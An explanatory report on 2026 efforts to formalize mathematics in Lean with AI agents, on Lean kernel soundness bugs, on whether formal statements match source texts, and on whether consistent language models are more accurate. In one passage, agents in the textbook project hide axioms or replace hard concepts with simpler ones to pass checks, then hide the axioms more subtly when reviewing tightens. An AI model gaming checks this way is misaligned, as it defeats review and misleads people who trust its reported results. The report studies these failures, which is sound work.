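Mathematics is the easiest subject to formalize on a large scale because mathematicians define their terms and try to prove what they claim. Several projects in 2026 translated whole textbooks rather than single theorems. Gloeckle and colleagues translated a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics, an advanced form of counting. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) then applied a similar method to 26 textbooks, producing a collection called ATLAS. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) translated a logic textbook without relying on an existing library.

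The largest of these projects drew on many separate texts. Finite groups describe symmetries, and the "simple" ones are the building blocks of all the others. Mathematicians have classified every finite simple group, but the proof is spread over hundreds of papers and books by about a hundred people. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalized four major theorems from this work in *FormaTheoria*, but not the whole classification.

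| Project | Source | Lean code (lines) | Time or cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 1 textbook | 130,000 | One week, about $100,000 | Spot checks and some changes to the instructions |
| Rammal and colleagues | 26 textbooks | 484,000 | About a week per book | None, or a few messages a day |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 textbook | 85,000 | Six person-months of expert work | Experts rewrote about 30% of the major definitions and core theorems |
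| Nie and colleagues | 15 sources | 994,000 | About seven months | People dealt with problems the agents couldn't resolve |

For comparison, Mathlib, the main Lean library, has about 2.2 million lines and has been growing since 2017. The theorems that Nie and colleagues formalized include the Feit–Thompson theorem, which had taken a human team six years in another proof assistant. But the human version was much shorter, and Nie and colleagues caution that a formalization built quickly isn't necessarily concise or easy to reuse.

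Translating all of mathematics is still expensive. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that mathematicians would need 1,000 to 10,000 formalized textbooks before they could routinely formalize new research. At $100,000 per book, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion. They think better software could make the process three to ten times cheaper, even if language models don't improve.

The headline figures are also easy to misread. Gloeckle's agents completed all 340 selected definitions and theorems. ATLAS completed 2,855 of 4,007 (71%), with rates ranging from 99% for a book on real analysis to 40% for one on Lie groups. A theorem could count as complete even if it relied on another selected theorem whose proof was unfinished. Feng and colleagues report proving 86% of the theorems and lemmas in their textbook, but also that only 81 of 145 (56%) have fully machine-verified proofs. The gap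 may come from theorems whose own proofs are finished but rely on theorems whose proofs are not.

ATLAS isn't yet one unified body of mathematics. Rammal and colleagues formalized each of its 26 books separately, so each resembles a microtheory with its own conventions. They say that people are still needed to reconcile these conventions.

Feng and colleagues used their textbook to test 17 language models. In the main test, a model received one item from the book and all the formal definitions it needed. The best models translated only 20.3% of the items correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, produced valid Lean code for 98.5% of the items, but only 18.0% matched the reference. When a model had to translate a whole subsection at once, no model scored above 7%. Adding related but irrelevant definitions also lowered Sonnet's score without step-by-step reasoning, from 15.0% to 12.8%.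 The marking could reject a reasonable translation that differed from the reference, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. They still suggest that much of the larger projects' success comes from repeated attempts and review.

### How mistakes come to light

A wrong definition often makes a later theorem impossible to prove. In the logic textbook, one rule lets a proof move from a statement about an arbitrary object to a statement about everything, provided the argument assumes nothing about that object. Without this condition, assuming that one person is tall would prove that everyone is tall. The condition came at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the rule, and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert found the missing condition.

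This warning doesn't always work. In the combinatorics textbook, agents wrote two definitions of a procedure for rearranging a table of numbers. The definitions disagreed, and both were wrong. Other agents proved the results that happened to hold for the faulty versions. When a result was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definitions.

Agents also found ways around the checks. Rammal and colleagues report that some hid axioms deep in the code or replaced a difficult concept with a much simpler one, which could affect many other statements. Stricter reviewing reduced this, but agents then hid the axioms more subtly.

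These projects therefore use language models to compare the formal statements with the originals. In *FormaTheoria*, reviewers sent back 11 of the 14 sections in one part of the project after the first review. In a small test on ten definitions and theorems, the system translated six correctly without review, nine with detailed feedback from a reviewer, and all ten when the reviewer also had better instructions. Ten items are too few to establish an error rate, but review does catch mistakes that Lean accepts.

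More mechanical checks can help too. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) recommends testing that a theorem's assumptions can be met, since a theorem about objects that can't exist is true but useless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a test of this kind with a language model's judgement and numerical checks. Numerical checks can reveal an error without a proof, for example when a translated formula gives the wrong value for a particular number.

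Human experts make mistakes as well. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. Experts translated the statements by hand and reviewed them, but language models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

The models also found seven papers in which the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing, usually a trivial one. Nie and colleagues found missing conditions and an indexing error in their sources, some of which also used the same name for different objects or defined the same object in different ways. Agents could connect equivalent definitions by proving them equivalent. When an agent couldn't find a repair that the sources supported, it passed the problem to a person.

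### What law, medicine and news lack

No one seems to have translated a body of law, medical research or news on the scale of these mathematical projects. Cyc is still the best-known attempt to formalize general knowledge.

The most important difference is that mathematicians prove their claims from a small set of axioms. The longest chain of dependencies in *FormaTheoria* has 458 steps, but a reader doesn't have to check that all 458 statements mean what their authors intended. Lean checks the proofs, so the reader only needs to check the final theorem and the definitions it relies on. A mistranslated lemma can make the proof harder, but Lean won't accept a false theorem because of it.

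In medicine, a statement such as "this drug raises the risk of bleeding" rests on observations and can't be derived from axioms, so it has to enter the system as a premise. A conclusion that depends on twenty such premises needs twenty faithful translations, so the 36% figure applies in full if the errors are independent. Mistakes are also less likely to be caught. If a translator changes a maximum dose from 4 mg to 40 mg, no proof will fail, and a solver will detect the error only if another statement in the corpus contradicts the new limit.

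Disagreements are also harder to settle outside mathematics. A proof can show which of two conflicting mathematics books is right, but when two news reports give different death counts, someone has to look for evidence outside the corpus. The reports may also have been correct on different days, so every formula needs a date. Laws change as well, and a statement can be true in one country and false in another. Legal systems have rules for resolving conflicts, such as letting a later law override an earlier one, but a translator then needs a logic that allows exceptions.

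The meaning of legal terms such as "reasonable care" depends on how courts apply them. Tax law is more promising, because it defines many of its terms and contains a lot of arithmetic. Even there, VeriCoT could verify only 15% of a language model's reasoning, even though it was working on one question at a time rather than a whole corpus.

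## What does a passed check leave unverified?

Suppose a verifier accepts the claim that Ana may not take leave. Before her manager relies on this, there are four questions to ask:

1. Is the verifier itself correct? A bug could make it accept an invalid proof.
2. Does the proof prove the formal statement?
3. Does the formal statement mean the same as the text? The handbook may have meant "if" where the formula has "if and only if".
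4. Are the premises true? The records may show 8 months' service when Ana has worked for 18.

If the verifier is correct, a passed check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still misrepresent the text, and the premises may be false.

The clearest examples are in mathematics. In 2026, AI companies published formal proofs too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians had to work out how much to trust them.

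### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean accepted it, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. A proof that exploited this gap could establish a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because another part of the software catches the mistake first.

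Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote independently. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed, but Kumar's copy was a week old. The proof passed both checkers because the old nanoda wrongly accepted the same expression that Lean failed to inspect. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since a false proof has to exploit a separate bug in each, but users need current versions of both. A checker is less useful if it copies the original's design. Lean4lean, another checker, shared Lean's bug because its code for these definitions follows the official kernel.

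Paulson (2026) questions the value of checking proofs with a second program. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also objects to the memory needed to store proofs for the second program.

Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not through a published false theorem, so Paulson's observation may still hold. But a model trained to pass a checker may also search for gaps, and a second checker would have blocked attempts to exploit these ones. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three further soundness problems that AI testing found and developers fixed.

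Lean now comes with two proof checkers whose reliability has been mathematically proved, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that a standard kind of set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause a wrong answer, so the developers also translated it into the programming language Rust and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

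### Which statement did Lean check?

A perfect checker can still check the wrong statement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He proposes four tests, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises:

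- Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Programs can do most of the work for the last three, but comparing the statements takes someone who understands both. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A translator might write:

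∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ (n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

The statement that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in the natural numbers looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical but would reject any proof of it, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because a trivial proof may then pass, as it can with an empty program specification.

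Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked Buzzard to look at the result. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he couldn't vouch for the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Xena says that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but also gives the number as 290, which would be 40%. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that it does.

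A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to think the other formalizations will fail his tests, but many have not yet been through all of them.

Comparing statements becomes much harder if the Lean version relies on new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

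He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument is weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as a definition so broad that it covers groups it shouldn't.

### A proved theorem and an unchecked argument

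Even if the theorem is right, Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem faithfully, and the AI only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts. The second is to translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of every definition, statement and proof.

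They show the difference with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the faulty factorisation gives −1 and the correct one gives 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean's approval of that proof does not verify the original argument.

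An AI system that revises a proof until Lean accepts it may repair a mistake in the original argument or replace the whole argument. Lean doesn't compare the accepted proof with the original, so a passed check doesn't show that the original argument was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that this happened with OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

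In one step, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The written step may still be correct. It relies on a sum over pairs of whole numbers k, with terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and in two dimensions such a sum is finite for any power above 2. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead, so it doesn't check the written argument.

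In another step, the written proof bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between two possible solutions. Lean's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses other inequalities. Neither bound clearly replaces the other. Lean's version also holds at every moment, rather than almost every moment as in the written proof.

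Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they want mathematicians to review it as carefully as any other. A wrong explanation of a true theorem could mislead both people who try to build on its ideas and AI systems that train on it.

How serious the charge is depends on what OpenAI meant the Lean code to do. The company says the code contains formalizations of the "results" in its papers. The mismatches are harmless if "results" means the main theorems, but the description is inaccurate if it includes every intermediate result.

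In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that members of the Lean community had tested the Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. He wasn't responding to Bastounis and colleagues, and his point doesn't answer their charge, because more checkers can confirm that the Lean proof is valid but not that it follows the written one. Superinteressante adds that mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original Navier–Stokes problem, which is a separate question about what the statement means.

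Translating a whole text faithfully is harder still. Bastounis and colleagues quote criticisms of ATLAS, the collection of 26 textbooks that Rammal and colleagues translated. One member of the Lean community looked at a book in which the system had reportedly formalized 56% of the selected statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another reported that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion rather than a systematic audit, but they suggest that ATLAS's 71% completion rate may greatly overstate how much of the text was translated faithfully.

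### Could a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. In their example, a textbook takes an equation with a number n and several unknowns, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

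The algebra is easy, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. This has a solution for every n, because x can equal n and y can be 0. So there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

Lean might accept a translation anyway. Its library function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that used this function would set n to 0 and r to 1, and the proof would pass even though n has no meaning in the original.

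The problem is easy to see for x + y = n. A theorem shows that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation of this kind with at least nine unknowns, whether n exists. This holds even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

The oracle could determine whether the equation has a solution for a particular n by determining whether a search for one would ever stop. The program could then try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found a value with no solution, but if every value has a solution, it would run forever. The theorem shows that no other method avoids this difficulty in every case. The problem gets harder without limit as definitions alternate more often between "for all" and "there exists". This is the basis for the paper's informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational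 problem".

The theorem assumes a translator that correctly returns either a faithful translation or a refusal in every possible case. It doesn't apply to a translator that can also answer "I don't know", the way a solver can return "unknown". The theorem also doesn't establish how often such definitions occur in real texts, where mathematicians usually prove that an object exists before they use it. A translator could add the missing condition, "if such an n exists", and flag the addition for the reader.

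The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator but still allows a useful one. The default value of 0 is a greater concern in practice because it can hide a mistake even in an easy case.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A much larger Lean proof appeared on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that whenever ζ(s) = 0, the real part of s is ½, except in the "trivial" cases where s is −2, −4, −6 and so on.

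Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, then released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified both the statement and the proof using several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

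Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that he also rebuilt the project on a computer with no network connection and got a byte-for-byte identical proof file. Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools also compared the statement being proved with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and found that they matched. The proof covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions too, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

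On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that the institute had found a fault.

Many mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human yet understands it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, found no errors, and has published a draft explanation of the proof's methods.

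Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) argues that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman, who was writing about OpenAI's papers a week before Alpöge's announcement, says he doesn't know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This is a good reason to keep working on the explanation. But people don't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check, and dozens of people have compiled the proof.

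### Why an everyday claim is harder to check

The Riemann proof is enormous, but the hypothesis takes only one line to state in Mathlib. A mathematician can compare that line with the usual statement without reading the proof. A claim about Ana's leave is just as short, but checking that its translation is faithful is much harder.

| Question | Riemann hypothesis | "Ana may take leave" |
|---|---|---|
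| Is the verifier correct? | Several checkers agree | Systems often rely on one solver |
| Does the proof prove the formal statement? | Yes | Yes, if the verdict is "entailed" and the solver is correct |
| Does the formal statement match the text? | It matches a definition that experts had already reviewed | A language model writes a new translation |
| Are the premises true? | The proof needs only three standard axioms | The handbook or records may be wrong or out of date |

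The Riemann hypothesis has a precise meaning that mathematicians agree on. Its Lean statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by choosing a convenient translation. The statement depends on other definitions, including the definition of the zeta function, but experts have reviewed those too.

The claim about Ana has no standard formal version to check a translation against. Its meaning depends on which handbook applies, when she wants the leave and what the company meant by its rule. "May" could mean that she has permission or only that she might be away. Two managers could reasonably translate the claim differently.

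AWS's customers can review the formal version of a handbook in advance, but this catches only some translation errors. Running more solvers on the same translation doesn't catch the rest. If the translator writes 8 months as 18, ten independent solvers will all return the same wrong result.

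## Does greater consistency make a model more reliable?

A consistency check can't establish that a particular claim is true, but it might still make a model right more often across thousands of claims. To judge this, we need to know whether models that contradict themselves less are also more accurate, whether forcing a model to be consistent raises its accuracy, and whether a formal verifier still helps a model that already reasons well.

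### Are more consistent models more accurate?

Gu and Chen tested five models on 350 groups of five questions. In one group, the plain question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Of the other four versions, one gives the rule as a contrapositive ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"), one uses a single negative in the question, one uses a double negative, and one changes only the style. The table shows how often each model got the plain question right and how often it got all five versions right. "Reasoning" means that the researchers turned on the model's option to reason before answering.

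| Model | Plain question (%) | All five versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the plain questions, but the share of questions they got right in all five versions differed by 26 percentage points. If the rewordings had been no harder than the plain questions and the errors had been independent, both models would have got all five versions right about 95% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contrapositives (72.4%) and double negatives (84.6%). It scored 98.7% when only the style changed.

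Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but seemed to do nothing for GPT-5.4. A drop on 50 groups of questions about "all" and "some" offset GPT-5.4's gains on the rest. In those 50 groups, reasoning cut the share in which it answered all five versions correctly from 92% to 20%. With reasoning, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and all of these answers counted as wrong under the answer key. In the other groups, reasoning raised the share from 85.7% to 97.7%.

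The answer key for these questions would be worth checking. In first-order logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not entail "some unicorns have horns", because there may be no unicorns. A model that reasons carefully could therefore reject an inference that most people accept. Gu and Chen reviewed the answers by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed.

Their test also can't reveal a model that is consistently wrong, because a group counts as consistent only if all five answers are right. Studies that measure the two properties separately have found very different relationships between them:

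- *Small models, medical questions.* In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers when the style of the prompt changed, but it was also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent and scored 49.0% to 65.0%.
- *Paraphrased test questions.* *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency for smaller models and +0.79 for larger ones.
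- *Syllogisms.* *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between models' accuracy and how steady their answers stayed when the subject matter changed.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions in two wordings and gets 95% right in each. It is wrong on 5% of the questions in each wording, so its answers can differ on at most 10% and must match on at least 90%. If it gets only 50% right in each, its answers could match anywhere from never to always. Accurate models therefore have to be fairly consistent, while a weak model may be consistent because of a habit, such as preferring the first option.

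### Simple facts about time, place and family

Lists of related facts allow a stricter test. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to compare every pair in a set, for example by which came first or which US city lay further east. If a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, no timeline can fit its answers. The inconsistency score is the percentage of pairs whose answers would have to be reversed to fit a single order.

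No model was consistent throughout. On a set of twenty items from ancient history, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5%, GPT-4o 13.7%, o4-mini 14.7% and Llama 3 8B 25.9%. GPT-4o was perfectly consistent about the east-to-west order of twenty US cities, but Llama 3 8B scored 82.2%.

In another test, the models read ten facts about an eleven-person family and had to work out the other relationships. The facts determined the right answers, so the scores are error rates, ranging from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 9.8%, described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

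A model with a perfect consistency score could still give false answers. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could consistently place every country at the North Pole.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Many systems act on a model's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability are true. Calibration is an average over many claims, so a calibrated model can still give inconsistent probabilities to related claims.

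Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* with 160 items that each had three possible labels. In one set, the labels described whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. They asked how likely it was that a given label applied and, separately, how likely it was that it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

Researchers compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, but by only 0.122 when they asked it to write its probabilities down. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from how the probabilities are extracted. With the next-word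 method, Qwen in effect answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

Jev was also more inconsistent than this test alone would show. When Li and colleagues asked it about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When the total is above 1, anyone who treats the three probabilities as covering every possible answer will overestimate at least one.

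Jev's most probable label matched the reference answer for 63.8% of the items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen. A difference of 12 items between two systems is weak evidence on whether consistency and accuracy go together. A program that ignored the items and gave every label a probability of one third would pass all these tests.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison using forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wanted a way to judge forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they tested whether forecasters built on 2024 models followed ten rules of probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

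The more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Violations of one rule, that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both, correlated most strongly with the Brier score, reaching 0.92. But for the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

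Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested only a small selection of forecasters. They left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% to every question, and those forecasters might have been consistent but inaccurate. They also cite Raj and others, who found little or no correlation between consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

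### Can inconsistency warn of a mistake?

Disagreement between one model's answers may show which ones to doubt, even if consistent models aren't always more accurate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes repeated runs of AI agents on the same tasks. When an agent's runs of a task followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when they followed four or more.

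Much of this difference came from task difficulty, since agents tend to be both consistent and accurate on easy tasks. On hard tasks, consistency was not a sign of accuracy. The agents were consistent in 61 cases, and the automatic marking counted 52 of these as wrong. Some were marking errors, but the paper estimates that about 70% were real mistakes that the agent kept repeating.

The value of the warning also depends on the model. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when Jev was unsure about the statement, but by only 0.018 when it was most confident. With the next-word method, the average difference for Qwen was nearly as large when it was confident (0.272) as when it was unsure (0.296). A large difference would therefore suggest that Jev was unsure, but would reveal little about Qwen's confidence.

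### Does enforcing consistency raise accuracy?

Suppose a model asserts that Percy is an albatross and that Percy is a penguin. From past experience, we expect claims like the first to be true 90% of the time and claims like the second 60%, independently of each other. Percy can't be both, so we have to rule out the case in which both claims are true and rescale the probabilities of the other cases to add up to 1.

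| Albatross | Penguin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.783 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.130 |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.087 |

If the model keeps both claims, it will be right about one of them unless both are false, so it has an average of 0.91 judgements right out of 2. There are two ways to repair the conflict by rejecting one claim:

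- *Reject "penguin".* The model is right about both claims with probability 0.783 and about one with probability 0.087, for an average of 1.65.
- *Reject "albatross".* The model is right about both with probability 0.130 and about one with probability 0.087, for an average of 0.35.

Both repairs make the model equally consistent, but one nearly doubles the number of correct judgements and the other cuts it by more than half. Choosing between them at random would give an average of 1.00 correct judgements, only slightly better than leaving the contradiction alone. Almost all of the benefit comes from knowing which claim to trust. BeliefBank's solver used the model's confidence and the weights of the rules to decide this, which usually worked but also led to a rat being wrongly classified as a cat.

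Lin and colleagues found something similar when they repaired the models' answers about the positions of US states. They reversed the answers that didn't fit, then drew a map from the resulting order. GPT-4o's map roughly resembled the United States, with some states out of place. Qwen2-7B's map was close to random, although its repaired answers were just as consistent. Repair worked well when errors were rare, because there were then enough correct answers to override the wrong ones.

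An early experiment shows how much can depend on the checker. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021), a small language model wrote stories about families, one sentence at a time. GPT-3 translated each sentence into logic, and the logic solver Z3 tested it against the story so far and a few rules, such as "nobody is their own child". If a sentence failed, the model tried again, up to ten times.

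Readers compared each rejected sentence with its replacement and chose the one that made more sense. They preferred the replacement 84% of the time when the story began with text written by people, and 79% when a model had written most of the opening. Nye and colleagues also tried a neural natural language inference model in place of Z3 and the rules. Readers preferred its replacements only 51% and 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

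These figures cover only the sentences that the checker rejected, so they don't show how much better the stories were as a whole. They also measure the coherence of fiction rather than factual accuracy. The language models were much weaker than today's, and a modern neural judge might do far better.

In another test, Nye and colleagues had a program follow instructions such as "walk to the big square" on a grid. It predicted a series of moves and, separately, a destination. If the moves led somewhere else, at least one prediction had to be wrong. The destination was easier to predict, so the researchers kept it and looked for other moves that would reach it. This raised accuracy on one set of instructions from 57.2% to 74.7% without further training. The method worked because they knew in advance which prediction to trust.

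### Why consistent forecasts may not be better ones

There is a mathematical argument that enforcing consistency should help with probabilities. As Li and colleagues mention, for any inconsistent set of probabilities there is a consistent set that gets a better total score, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues tested a method based on this idea. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, their method replaces p with

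p′ = √(p(1 − q)) / [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

and replaces q with 1 − p′. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The total score of these two forecasts improves by 0.223 whether or not the event happens.

This guarantee covers the two forecasts together, but not the one that someone originally asked for. The method in effect averages the two, which makes the better one worse. If the event happens, the averaged forecast of 75% is worse than the original 90%.

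Paleka and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o-mini using several rules. The forecasts became more consistent with the rule in use, but not reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate. The researchers tried only a few versions because the method was expensive, so a version that enforced all ten rules might do better. The null result is still important because the same paper found that consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, yet making a forecaster more consistent did not give it the knowledge that made other forecasters good.

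The common method of asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer has also had mixed results. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. Using five attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%.

These results are weak evidence because Mehta's set-up, perhaps its limit on answer length, may have lowered the newer models' scores. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 94.6% on problems from the same collection.

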